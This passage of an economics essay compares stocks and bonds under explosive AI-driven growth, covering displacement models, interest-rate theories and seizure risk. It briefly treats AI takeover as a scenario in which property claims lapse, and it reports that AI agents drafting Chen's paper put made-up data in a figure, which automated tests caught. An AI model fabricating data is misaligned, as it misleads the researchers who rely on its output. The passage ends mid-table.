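An index fund would replace the losers with newcomers, but it would have to buy them with whatever its shares in the old companies were still worth. The computer may be a misleading precedent, though, because several of the largest companies in today's index are building AI themselves, so the index might already include the winners rather than add them a decade later.

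### Shares in the new technology

Buying shares in the newcomers is risky even if their technology succeeds. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Someone who bought at the peak had lost three quarters of their money by then, even though the internet went on to transform the economy.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain how share prices can rise and then fall without anyone behaving irrationally. At first, a new technology affects only a few small companies, so its failure would hardly matter to most investors. If it does well, the rest of the economy starts to adopt it, and any disappointment would then hurt everyone at once. Investors demand a higher return for a risk they cannot avoid by diversifying, which pushes share prices down. Prices rise while good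 news about profits outweighs this effect, and fall once it no longer does.

Their data fit this story fairly well. When the rest of the market moved by 1%, Nasdaq tended to move by about 1% in 1997 and 2% in 2002. For US railway shares, the figure rose from 0.2% in 1850 to 1.8% in 1856, as railways became the main form of transport. Railway shares then fell further than others. The early railway evidence is thin, because no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway companies.

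Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, show that the fall in prices in Pástor and Veronesi's main example depends on the odd assumption that the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a fixed date. When they let the economy adopt the technology at any time, prices rose steadily in the standard version of the model. They also found that internet companies' profitability was falling during the crash, which is a simpler reason for their shares to fall. The share prices and profitability of AI companies rose together from late 2022 to the end of 2025.

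This criticism is persuasive, at least as an account of the internet crash. The original model also assumes that the new companies are too small to affect investors' wealth, which poorly describes an industry where one newcomer lists at $1.5 trillion. If growth were ten times as fast, nearly everyone's consumption would depend on AI, and the discounting effect could be much larger than in either historical case.

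### Bottlenecks

Even companies that kept their customers might lose the gains to their suppliers. If AI makes labour and machines abundant, growth will depend on whatever is still scarce, and the owner of that scarce input can charge almost as much as it is worth to buyers. Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production into labour, capital and land, where "land" covers any useful thing that people cannot make more of. Someone who expects land to become valuable after AGI may mean it in this broad sense, rather than houses or farms.

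Suppose a data centre earns $100 million a year and costs $60 million a year to build and run, including $10 million for electricity. If anyone can build a data centre but the supply of electricity is fixed, rival builders will bid up the price of electricity until each data centre pays about $50 million a year for it and the $40 million surplus is gone. The power company then earns five times as much for the same electricity.

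The bottleneck could be obscure. Chip-making depends on ultra-pure quartz, much of which comes from one small area of the Appalachian mountains. If chips limited the growth of the whole economy and quartz limited the supply of chips, the owners of the quartz mines could charge far more for the same rock. Owners of chip factories could also charge far more for production capacity until another factory was built.

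A small investor can hardly buy land in this sense. They would have to predict which input will run short, and its value could collapse as soon as a person or AI system found a substitute. Many of the likely candidates belong to governments, private owners or divisions of much larger companies. An ordinary house is a poor alternative because its price depends largely on what people who work nearby can pay, and AI might lower their wages.

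No fund holds whatever turns out to be scarce. But a broad stock index fund includes energy, mining and chip companies, so its owner would recover some of what the other companies lost.

### How much can leak away

Dividends per share are unlikely to keep pace with an explosive boom, but stocks can beat bonds even if they don't. Suppose output reaches ten times what it would have been without the boom, while listed companies' share of it falls by four fifths. If the companies pay out the same fraction of their income and issue no extra shares, their dividends are 10 × 0.2, or twice what they would have been, while a bond's payment is unchanged. This makes s about 0.3 in the earlier formula. With γ at 1, the dividend keeps 20% of its present value and the bond payment keeps 10%.

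Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy about 11 times as large as ten years of 2% growth. The dividend paid at the end would therefore exceed a bond payment unless shareholders lost more than 91% of their share of output, which is about the same break-even loss as for seizure. After twenty years, they would have to lose more than 99% for the bond to pay more.

Several moderate losses can together cancel shareholders' gains from a boom. If competition halves profits as a share of output, and private companies and the owners of bottlenecks take 60% of what is left, listed companies keep a fifth of their original share. If the boom makes output ten times what it would otherwise have been, their total dividends double. But if they also have to double the number of shares to pay for their investments, each existing share receives only what it would have received without the boom, as a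 bond does.

These figures are for the whole index, and most individual shares could do much worse. Suppose an index holds ten equal companies. Nine go bankrupt, and the tenth pays twenty times its old dividend. The index's dividends double, but an investor who picks one of the ten at random beforehand has a 90% chance of losing everything.

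## When investors lose their own income to AI

People who own index funds usually also have jobs, which often pay for most of what they buy. Most of the calculations so far assumed that investors get richer along with the economy. If AI takes over their work, they could become poorer than they are today while output grows explosively, and a fixed payment would then be worth more to them than it is now. Economists use "displacement" to mean a fall in the typical investor's share of consumption because AI takes over the source of their income.

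### Profits that nobody can buy in advance

Owning the whole stock market does not fully protect an investor against displacement, because much of the profit from new inventions goes to people who have not started their companies yet, and nobody can buy a share of that profit today. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas explained this in 2012, and Chen builds on their work.

Suppose today's households consume $100 in total. Over twenty years output doubles, but the founders and early backers of new companies end up with 60% of it, so today's households have only $80. With γ at 1, and ignoring impatience, an extra dollar is then worth 1.25 times as much to them as it is now, so they would pay $1.25 today for a bond that pays $1 in that future. Someone who looked only at total output, ignoring who received it, would value the same bond at 50 cents.

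In the 2012 model, new companies gradually displace existing investors. Shares in fast-growing companies do relatively well when displacement speeds up, so investors accept lower returns on them for that protection. Tsai and Wachter instead explain why these shares have returned less than cheap ones by arguing that investors pay for a chance at a great boom. The two explanations have very different implications for bonds, because a dollar becomes less valuable to investors when they share in a boom, but more valuable when displacement has reduced their income.

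In *Heterogeneity and Asset Prices*, Gârleanu and Panageas argue that interest rates can also be low even if total output grows with no uncertainty. Each generation still doesn't know how much of that output it will get, and that uncertainty affects what its members will pay for safe assets.

### A household that fears AI

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applies displacement to AI in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests, chose the best of five drafts, had the agents revise it repeatedly, and corrected a few remaining errors by hand. The tests twice detected made-up data in the agents' opening figure. Chen's preface lists flaws that remain, including a proposition that is false as written. The main results are still sound given the assumptions. The model is simple enough to solve again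 from scratch, and doing so gives the same prices.

Chen divides people into two groups. A typical household trades listed stocks and sets their prices. AI owners hold restricted equity, which means founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies, and claims on companies that do not exist yet. The household can't buy any of it. (Anthropic's listing has made this only slightly less true.)

In an ordinary year, everyone's consumption grows by 2%. Each year also has a probability p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In a singularity, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of what it did before. A fraction ξ of singularities kill everyone instead. If people survive, another singularity can follow in any later year and halve the household's share again.

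Listed companies gain from a singularity. AI stocks' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, because they gain a fifth of the 85% that other stocks paid. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI stocks pay 3.2 times as much as before and other stocks pay 1.2 times as much.

Chen sets γ at 4, near the top of the range that economists usually consider. At that value, losing a quarter of its consumption makes an extra dollar worth 0.75^−4, or about 3.2 times as much to the household. (It is a coincidence that this matches the rise in AI dividends.)

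To price a stock, one compares the present value of next year's dividend with the size of this year's. The ratio, A, averages over the ordinary case and the singularity:

A = β × (1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × M × d]

Here β is 0.96 and reflects impatience, g is the ordinary growth rate, M is the 3.2-fold rise in the value of a dollar, and d is the factor by which the dividend rises. Extinction contributes nothing. The dividend in two years is worth A² times this year's, the next A³, and so on, and these add up to

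P/D = A / (1 − A)

This formula is exact for other stocks but can be badly wrong for AI stocks, because it applies the same 3.2-fold rise in AI dividends to every singularity. A second singularity would raise them only about 2.1-fold, since AI stocks would already have a larger share. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the formula gives AI stocks a price of 76 times dividends. Chen reports 26.5, from an exact calculation that tracks the share from one singularity to the next.

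The table gives some of Chen's results. The first row and the last column are additions that follow from the same assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Fraction that cause extinction | AI stocks (price / dividend) | Other stocks (price / dividend) | Safe real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 11.5% |
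| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 11.1% |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. Almost all of this gap comes from the household's fear of losing income. If the household kept its full share of consumption in a singularity, AI stocks would trade at about 9.1 times dividends and other stocks at 8.8, even though AI dividends would more than triple.

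The protection is expensive. A household that spends $100,000 a year stands to lose $25,000 of that. To replace the loss with dividends, it would need extra AI shares that currently pay about $11,400 a year. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about $300,000. Replacing the loss with other stocks would cost about $1.7 million. So even if founders sold their stakes freely, many workers could not afford enough shares unless they could borrow against wages that AI might eliminate.

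Chen's only evidence that this fear is behind actual AI share prices is a rough comparison. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since 2015. But Chen acknowledges that part of this reflects higher earnings, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same AI companies. The model's accounts are also odd, because listed companies pay out everything the economy consumes, which leaves it unclear where wages and the profits of private companies come from.

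### A safe bond in the same model

Chen does not price a bond, but adding one is straightforward. A safe, inflation-protected bond pays the same amount whatever happens, so its one-year price is

β × (1 + g)^−γ × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × M]

If a singularity is impossible, this gives a real interest rate of 12.8%. With a 1% yearly chance and no extinction, the rate falls to 10.4%, because the household will pay extra for a payment that arrives when it most needs money. The economy's expected growth rises from 2% to about 2.5%, so applying the Ramsey rule to the whole economy would wrongly predict a higher rate. The rule still works when applied to the household's own consumption. Slightly lower expected consumption accounts for nearly half of the fall in the rate, and precautionary saving accounts for the rest.

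If the household kept its full share instead, the same 1% chance would raise the rate to 13.7%. AI thus makes bonds cheaper if the people pricing them end up with more than they have now, and more expensive if they end up with less. In Chen's example, output rises by half, so they end up with more only if they keep more than two thirds of their old share.

Long bonds gain the most from the lower rate. If the yearly chance went from zero to 1%, AI stocks would rise in price by about 180%, a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 90%, and other stocks by about 40%. An investor who expected the public to become more afraid of displacement would therefore do better with long bonds than with a stock index that excluded AI companies. If investors instead came to expect a boom they would share in, long bonds would do the worst of the three.

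In the singularity, stocks do better than the bond. The bond still pays $1 for every dollar promised, while other stocks pay 1.2 times their previous dividend and AI stocks pay 3.2 times theirs. Each dollar is also worth 3.2 times as much to the household as before, so the bond's payment is worth about 3.2 times what it was, other stocks' dividends about 3.8 times, and AI stocks' dividends about 10 times. Displacement therefore removes the main reason to expect bonds to lose value, but it doesn't make them better than stocks that keep paying.

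The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. A safe real rate of 12.8% is far above anything in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's data, and a valuation of 9.5 times dividends is less than a quarter of the market's valuation in 2018. Both figures are extreme largely because γ is set at 4 when consumption grows steadily. At γ = 1, the same threat of displacement would lower the safe rate only from 6.3% to 5.9%.

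### Prices without a limit, and taxes that restore one

If displacement is severe or likely enough, A rises above 1 and the stock has no finite price. In the baseline case without extinction, this happens to AI stocks once the yearly chance of a singularity exceeds about 2.8%, and to other stocks at about 3.8%. These infinite prices come from a high γ, which makes money very valuable to a household that has lost its income, whereas the earlier examples relied on a low γ.

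Chen also considers a much larger singularity, in which output rises tenfold and the household keeps only a twentieth of its old share. Its consumption halves, and a dollar becomes worth 16 times as much to it. If such an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and a 5% chance of being fatal when it does, neither AI stocks nor other stocks have a finite price. A safe bond still has one, and would have a real yield of about 5.3%. Chen attributes the infinite stock prices to a dollar becoming worth 160,000 times as much, but that figure leaves out the tenfold rise in output.

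Chen overstates the hedging value of AI stocks in this case by describing it as infinite. That result depends on the household expecting the same catastrophe repeatedly. If it could happen only once, AI stocks would trade at about 160 times dividends, which is very expensive but possible.

The government could reduce the household's losses by taxing AI owners after a singularity and giving the household the money. Chen assumes that some of the money is wasted, and that the fraction wasted grows with the tax rate. In the more wasteful of two cases, a 30% tax loses 27% of its revenue. After the tenfold jump in output, that tax would still raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level. Without the tax, consumption would fall by half.

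A larger economy makes compensation easier. After the larger singularity, a tax of about 4% would restore the household's old consumption. After the smaller one, in which output rises by only half, the tax would need to be about 22.5%. That is much higher but still possible, so Chen's suggestion that transfers become effective only with explosive growth seems too strong. It is harder to know whether AI owners would let a government tax them.

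Taxes like these would undo the case for bonds. Once the household's consumption is 3.5 times what it was, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% as much to it as before. If investors were sure of the 30% tax, the safe rate in the larger case would be about 13.3%, compared with 5.3% without the tax. An investor's view on bonds should therefore depend a lot on what they expect governments to do for people whose jobs disappear.

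Chen also asks whether the household would rather ban AI. In one example, a singularity has a 70% chance of raising the household's share and a 30% chance of halving it, γ is 10, and a ban costs 1% of consumption forever. The household prefers the ban, but would let AI go ahead if it could buy the restricted equity. The false proposition generalizes this result but mistakenly includes the risk of extinction. Chen says it holds without that risk.

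### A race to own AI labour

Chen's household cannot stop its share from falling. If it could secure a larger share by building wealth before AI arrived, it would have a strong reason to save now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that interest rates then rise sharply, even though the extra saving might be expected to lower them.

In this model, AI replaces all human workers on an uncertain date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A parameter λ sets how strongly each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on that date. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its earnings. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. If λ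 is 4, it gets 46% more.

Maresca uses two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive, one by Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected it sooner. The table shows interest rates in the first year, before AI arrives.

| Forecast | How AI labour depends on capital | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% |
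| Cotra | Much more strongly (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | In proportion (λ = 1) | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | Much more strongly (λ = 4) | 18.5% | 15.4% |

With the Cotra forecast, competition for AI labour cuts the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond to about a quarter of what it would be if everyone got an equal amount. (Once AI arrives, rates climb further, to about 31% by the formula in the paper, although the text has 35%.)

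High saving and high interest rates can coexist because capital and loans earn different returns. Suppose each household has $100,000 of capital and, if AI arrived next year, its future wages would be worth $300,000 per household. If λ is 1, an extra dollar of capital brings a claim on $3 of AI wages. With a 5% chance that AI arrives, this claim is worth 15 cents. Capital that earns 2% in production is therefore as attractive as a loan that pays 17%.

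As households save more, they build more machines and offices, and the productive return on each one falls. But they keep buying because these assets also give them a claim on AI labour. Nobody will lend at 2% when the same money could buy that claim, and everyone wants to borrow to buy more of it, so the interest rate rises until people are willing to lend. All households end up saving equally hard, so none gets ahead of the others, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

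Households in the model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. With λ at 0, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. Real households would respond far less, since many have little to spare and most of them probably don't think about AI's arrival.

The rise in interest rates also depends on excluding bonds from the wealth that earns a household AI labour. Maresca generally writes about wealth, but the formula counts only capital, so money lent to someone else earns the lender no AI labour. If bonds counted too, lenders would not need compensation for giving up AI labour. The interest rate would equal the productive return on capital, and heavy saving would push both down. It is hard to say which assumption is better. Shares in a company that runs AI systems give their owner a direct claim on AI labour that a Treasury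 bond does not, but a rich bondholder could sell the bonds and buy shares as AI's arrival approached, though perhaps at a much higher price.

In the model, the amount of AI labour also doesn't depend on how much people save. In practice, some savings would pay for data centres, which would increase the amount of AI and might bring it sooner. Extra saving would then be less wasteful than in the prisoner's dilemma, and lenders would have a reason to charge interest even without a race, because their money could fund new AI capacity.

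### Workers who can only lend

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that the safe rate falls almost to zero despite much faster growth, by assuming that some people live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets. According to the text quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, these people save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can save only through safe lending, so their extra saving pushes the safe rate down.

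The equity premium, the extra return on stocks, rises by contrast from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution. Shareholders therefore expect to earn over 20% a year while lenders earn almost nothing. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models. One possible explanation is that good news for AI makes shareholders richer but lowers the consumption workers expect, and that workers set the price of safe bonds.

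With a gap of 20 percentage points, anyone who could borrow at the safe rate would be tempted to do so and buy stocks, and enough borrowing would push the rate back up. The result therefore requires shareholders to be very wary of risk or unable to borrow much. Workers' demand for bonds must also be large enough to affect the rate. Workers lend to governments indirectly, through banks and pension funds, but rich investors and foreign central banks also lend to governments and may not fear for their wages.

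Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In one, the one-year rate reaches up to 18.5% before AI arrives, while in the other the safe rate is near zero. Both assume that AI takes over most or all human work and that growth rises enormously. A low bond yield could mean that investors don't expect this, or that they expect AI to take over their own work. Stocks do better than safe bonds in both papers, provided that owning stocks counts as owning capital.

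### The savings of the rich

Interest rates could also fall if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital. Rich people tend to save a larger part of their income, so this shift would raise total saving. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, combines this effect with an investment boom.

Workers in the model own nothing and spend their wages. Capital owners enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, as well as for what they can buy. Their impatience is ρ, as before, and θ measures how strongly they want wealth. Once their consumption C has settled down, the interest rate R must equal ρ − θC, because the taste for wealth makes them willing to save at a lower rate. For their wealth W to stay steady as well, they must consume exactly what it earns, so C equals R × W. Putting these together gives

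R = ρ / (1 + θW)

If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth triples, it falls to 1%.

Normally, adding capital also lowers the return on each unit, because there are only so many workers to use it. But AI capital does the work of people, so labour and machines can grow together and the return holds steady until data, power or some other input runs short. Over that range, the return on capital stays the same while the return its owners require falls. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states: little AI and a high interest rate, or a lot of AI and a low one. In the second state, workers get a smaller share of output but a higher wage, because they have more equipment to work with. Chen's household, by contrast, ends up poorer in absolute terms.

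In the July 2026 version, the economy moves from the first state to the second only if investors overestimate the return on AI capital for a while. Their optimism raises share prices, companies build more, and the heavy investment pushes interest rates up. Then the returns disappoint and investors slowly learn. If they start out expecting four percentage points a year too much and the error is down to two points after two years, it will be down to one point after six years. If companies have built enough before the optimism runs out, the capital remains and interest rates end up lower than before the boom. Otherwise, the economy slides back to the first state.

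In Caballero's May 2026 draft, rational investors made the transition without any such mistake, as long as each expected the others to keep prices high. A loss of confidence could then cause a crash with no change in the technology. In that version, large government deficits, higher borrowing costs for AI companies, or equipment that quickly becomes obsolete could each eliminate the high-investment state. The central claim about rational investors reversed between May and July, which is a little worrying. Caballero presents the model as an argument about what is possible and does not fit it to data.

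The saving channel seems plausible, and it does not require 30% growth or mass unemployment. But it holds interest rates down only after the owners have become much richer. A long bond's yield averages the high rates of the boom and the lower rates afterwards, so news of faster AI progress could raise or lower it.

High share prices are also temporary in both versions. The stock market is worth more at the end because there is more capital, but the price of each unit of capital relative to the cost of building it is no higher than before the boom. In the July version, interest rates during the boom match the return that investors mistakenly expect from shares. Someone who made short-term loans would therefore earn more than someone who bought shares after prices had jumped, even if the boom succeeded in filling the economy with useful AI.

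## Takeover, seizure and other ways shareholders could lose everything

Stocks beat long bonds in a boom only if companies keep paying whoever owns their shares. A share is an entry in an electronic register, and to turn it into money, its owner needs directors who declare dividends, courts that uphold shareholders' rights, and a state that enforces the courts' decisions. In an explosive boom, AI systems might do most of the work of all three, and very few people might control those systems.

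Today's rulers have a reason to respect people's property because they need those people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Rulers with enough capable AI would need them much less. The companies that ran the AI would also be worth far more than any company today, so there would be more to gain by seizing them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a "tail risk" in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

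The danger is therefore greatest in the same futures that make stocks attractive. Suppose an investor thinks a boom has a 10% chance of happening, and that shareholders would lose everything in half of all booms but only 1% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of losing everything is just under 6%, but the risk of seizure during a boom would halve the extra dividends the investor expects, because the stock's advantage over a bond comes from the boom.

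### Who would still get paid

"Losing everything" covers several different events, and they don't all treat lenders and shareholders alike.

| Event | Stocks | Government bonds | Company bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI systems take over, and people live but their property claims count for nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A political faction or a company's insiders seize power | Probably nothing, except for the new rulers' allies | Payment only if the new rulers choose to honour old debts | Payment only if the company survives and its contracts still hold |
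| A lawful government nationalises the company | Compensation, perhaps far below the shares' value | Full payment | Usually full payment, since the government takes on the debts |
| A lawful government taxes profits very heavily | Smaller dividends | Full payment | Full payment, unless the company fails |
| The people who control the company dilute other owners or divert its profits | Anything from a small loss to nothing | Full payment | Full payment, unless they empty the company |

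The takeover row assumes that the AI systems have no use for human law. But they might keep property law because they rely on it to trade with each other. Shareholders and bondholders would then both keep their claims, and shareholders would do better than bondholders.

Insiders who controlled a company's most capable AI could quietly seize its gains by using it for their own purposes while the company kept reporting modest profits. Lenders would still get their interest, but shareholders would never receive most of what the AI earned.

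Lawful governments have taken shareholders' gains while paying their own debts. From 1940, Britain taxed wartime excess profits, roughly those above a company's pre-war level, at 100%. When it nationalised its railways in 1948, it compensated the shareholders with government-guaranteed bonds. Both measures took away the chance of a large gain but left shareholders with something like a fixed payment.

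An ordinary profits tax would have to be extremely high to reverse the ranking of stocks and bonds. If a US company's profits grew tenfold, the federal tax rate would have to rise from 21% to about 92% to leave its shareholders with no more than they receive now. The increase would barely affect the company's lenders, because the company deducts their interest before calculating its taxable profit.

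### Futures in which nothing pays

Futures in which money is worthless do not affect the ratio of a stock's price to a bond's if both pay on the same date, as Andrews and Farboodi showed. In those futures the discount factor, M, is zero, so they add nothing to either price. (Financial theory usually assumes that M is always above zero, since otherwise investors could get a chance of a payment for free.)

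M is not zero in a takeover that people survive, because a destitute survivor would value an extra dollar enormously. But neither asset pays anything in this future, so it also contributes nothing to either price, and the result still holds.

The next table adds such futures to the earlier two-state example, with γ at 1 and a stock that pays $10 in the boom. In the last row, the investor's own consumption stays the same after the seizure.

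| Possible futures | Bond price | Stock price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ordinary, 50% boom | $0.55 | $1.00 |
| 30% ordinary, 30% boom, 40% neither pays | $0.33 | $0.60 |
| 50% ordinary, 10% boom, 40% neither pays | $0.51 | $0.60 |
| 50% ordinary, 10% boom, 40% only the bond pays | $0.91 | $0.60 |

In the second row, both prices fall by 40% and the stock is still worth about 1.8 times as much as the bond. Whether that ratio stays the same depends on the remaining futures keeping the same odds relative to each other.

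In the third row, the takeover happens only in what would otherwise have been a boom, and the stock is worth only about 1.2 times as much as the bond. This seems the more realistic case, since AI that could take over the world could probably also have produced a boom. Takeover risk can therefore remove most of the stock's advantage, so people who dismiss the risk because it "cancels out" are going too far. It can't make the bond the better asset, because there is still no future in which the bond pays more.

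Bonds do better than shares only in the fourth row, where someone honours debts but not shares. An investor who mainly fears extinction, or a takeover that ignores all human property, has a reason to save less or to buy things that would be useful anyway, but no reason to choose bonds over shares.

### A small risk every year

A stock's owner has to survive this risk every year, because so much of its value comes from distant dividends. If the yearly chance of total loss is h, the Gordon formula becomes

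P = D / (r + h − g)

The present value of a dividend falls by an extra h for each year the owner must wait for it, because the owner is less likely to survive to collect it or to still have a valid claim.

With r at 5% and g at 3%, a share that pays $1 a year is worth 1 / 0.02, or $50, if there is no risk of seizure. A 2% yearly risk of seizure reduces its value to 1 / 0.04, or $25. If the same risk applied to bonds, a thirty-year zero-coupon bond would lose about 45% of its value and a ten-year bond about 18%. Short bonds lose less because they are exposed for less time, but an investor who kept reinvesting in them would face the risk for just as long as the shareholder.

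A risk that investors already expect is not necessarily a reason to sell. Someone who buys the share at $25 gets a 4% dividend yield plus 3% growth, or 7% a year for as long as nobody seizes it. At $50 they would have earned 5%, and the extra 2 percentage points compensate them for the risk. Shareholders who bought before investors began to worry bear the loss from the fall in price.

The risk of seizure can also give a stock a finite price when it would not otherwise have one. With impatience at 2%, γ at 0.5 and permanent growth of 30%, r is 17% and the dividends have no finite total value. If there is also a 15% yearly chance of losing everything, r + h − g is 2%, and the stock is worth 50 times its dividend. A share price can therefore look ordinary even when investors expect very high profits, if they also see a very high risk of losing them.

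### How likely the loss would have to be

Suppose a stock and a bond cost the same, and a boom is certain. The bond pays $1. The stock pays $10, or nothing if someone seizes the shares. If the chance of seizure is q, the stock's expected payoff is $10 × (1 − q), which is more than $1 as long as q is below 90%.

A risk-averse investor would switch to bonds sooner. Choosing the stock gains them $9 if shareholders keep their property and costs them $1 if they don't, so the break-even condition is

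9 × (1 − q) × M(boom) = q × M(seizure)

If the investor will be ten times richer in the boom but no richer after a seizure, the $1 matters much more to them than its size suggests. The table gives the chance of seizure at which they would value the two assets equally.

| γ | Consumption unchanged after a seizure | Consumption halved after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only expected payoffs matter) | 90% | 90% |
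| 0.5 | 74% | 67% |
| 1 | 47% | 31% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |

At γ = 2, an 8% chance of seizure is enough to make the bond as good as a stock that would otherwise pay ten times as much, so critics of stocks are right that the 90% figure is misleading.

These lower figures apply to someone who would become rich in the boom even without the stock. A person with no other income would benefit much more from the $10. With γ at 1, they should put a fraction 1 − q/0.9 of their savings into stocks, which is two thirds if the chance of seizure is 30% and 44% if it is 50%. They should hold some bonds if there is any risk of seizure, and some stock unless that risk is 90% or more.

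These figures all assume that bonds always pay when shares don't. If bonds pay in only one seizure in ten, the break-even chance rises from 90% to 99% for someone who cares only about expected payoffs. In the column with unchanged consumption, it rises from 47% to 90% at γ = 1 and from 8% to 47% at γ = 2. The case for bonds therefore depends heavily on how often bonds still pay when shareholders lose everything.

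### Revolutions and hyperinflation

The Russian Revolution ruined both shareholders and bondholders. Investment Office, a financial website, estimates that Russia's listed companies were worth $982 million in 1913. In a study, Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee write that investors in Russian stocks and bonds "lost all their money" (quoted in Białkowski and Ronn, 2014, *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*).

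However, some bondholders had time to sell. The Soviet government repudiated the Tsar's bonds on 8 February 1918. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) reports that a typical one still traded in Paris at 55% of its face value the next day. Its price never fell below 45% before the end of 1919, and it reached 62.5% that October.

Oosterlinck's explanation is that investors could still imagine someone paying. The Bolsheviks might lose the civil war, and new countries such as Poland might accept part of the debt. The French government might also pay, since it had encouraged its citizens to buy the bonds, and 1.6 million investors in France registered claims on Russia in 1919. After Mexico repudiated loans in the 1860s, France had repaid its citizens about half of what they had invested.

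A foreigner who sold during those two years could thus save around half of the bond's face value if they found a buyer, though trading nearly stopped for months at a time. Those who waited got some compensation decades later but still lost about 99% of the present value. A global AI takeover would be worse for bondholders than the Russian Revolution, because there might be no outside government left to rescue them.

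The Shanghai stock market reopened in 1946 after the war with Japan, closed in 1949 when the Communists won, and stayed closed until December 1990. Historians of financial returns usually assume that shareholders and domestic bondholders both lost everything. A few shareholders may have done slightly better, because some companies had assets in Hong Kong or Taiwan. So domestic bonds did no better than stocks in either revolution.

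Investors who look only at the United States can easily miss such losses. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, US share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures exclude dividends.

Jorion and Goetzmann had to guess how much shareholders lost when a market disappeared for good, and assumed 75%. Białkowski and Ronn think the figure should be 100%, both for the Communist revolutions and for Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940, arguing that a regime that can strip some people of their rights can do it to anyone. A total loss is a reasonable assumption for Russia and China. It seems too high for France, where many owners kept their property, and Białkowski and Ronn themselves call it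 an upper bound.

The difference affects the comparison with bonds. If a boom had first raised dividends tenfold, a shareholder who then lost 75% would still receive 2.5 times as much as a bondholder who lost nothing.

In the German hyperinflation, bondholders did much worse than shareholders. A dollar cost about 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. Over that time, the value of a 1,000-mark bond fell from about $240 to less than a billionth of a dollar, although a law of 1925 restored a small part of some old debts. Shareholders suffered too, but they still owned part of companies that had kept their factories and whose debts inflation had wiped out. Global Financial Data's *GFD Guide to Total Returns* notes that in most episodes of very high inflation, the real value of stocks fell by more than 75%.

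Longer records also favour stocks. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that stocks returned more than bonds in all 21 countries with unbroken records since 1900. That group includes Germany and Japan, which both lost the Second World War, but leaves out Russia and China because their markets closed for decades. Across emerging markets, which had more upheaval than most, stocks returned 6.9% a year in dollars, compared with 2.6% for bonds.

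There are therefore few historical examples of shareholders losing everything while lenders got paid. In the closest ones, lawful governments usually took only part of what shareholders had.

### Would new rulers pay old debts?

An AI boom could differ from these cases because old debts would be cheap to repay. After twenty years of 30% growth, today's US federal debt would equal about half a percent of a year's output. A new regime might repay every bondholder to placate banks, pension funds and foreign governments. Letting shareholders keep their stakes, by contrast, would mean giving up a large part of the economy.

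This is probably the best argument for holding government bonds as protection against a seizure of power. The Soviet government had the opposite incentive in 1918, because it was poor and foreigners held about half of Russia's public debt.

But governments normally repay their debts partly because they want to borrow again, and rulers who owned most of a very productive economy would not need to borrow. A regime generous enough to repay bondholders might well support everyone else too, and an extra dollar would then be worth little. Bonds are most valuable if the new rulers respect old debts, take the shares, and leave ordinary people poor. That combination is possible, but it is only a small share of the ways things could go badly wrong.

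### Shareholders without control

Shareholders can also lose if the people who control a company stop running it for the shareholders' benefit, even without a revolution or a change in the law. Anthropic's listing shows how far control can already be separated from ownership. The company's October 2026 filing describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

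| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
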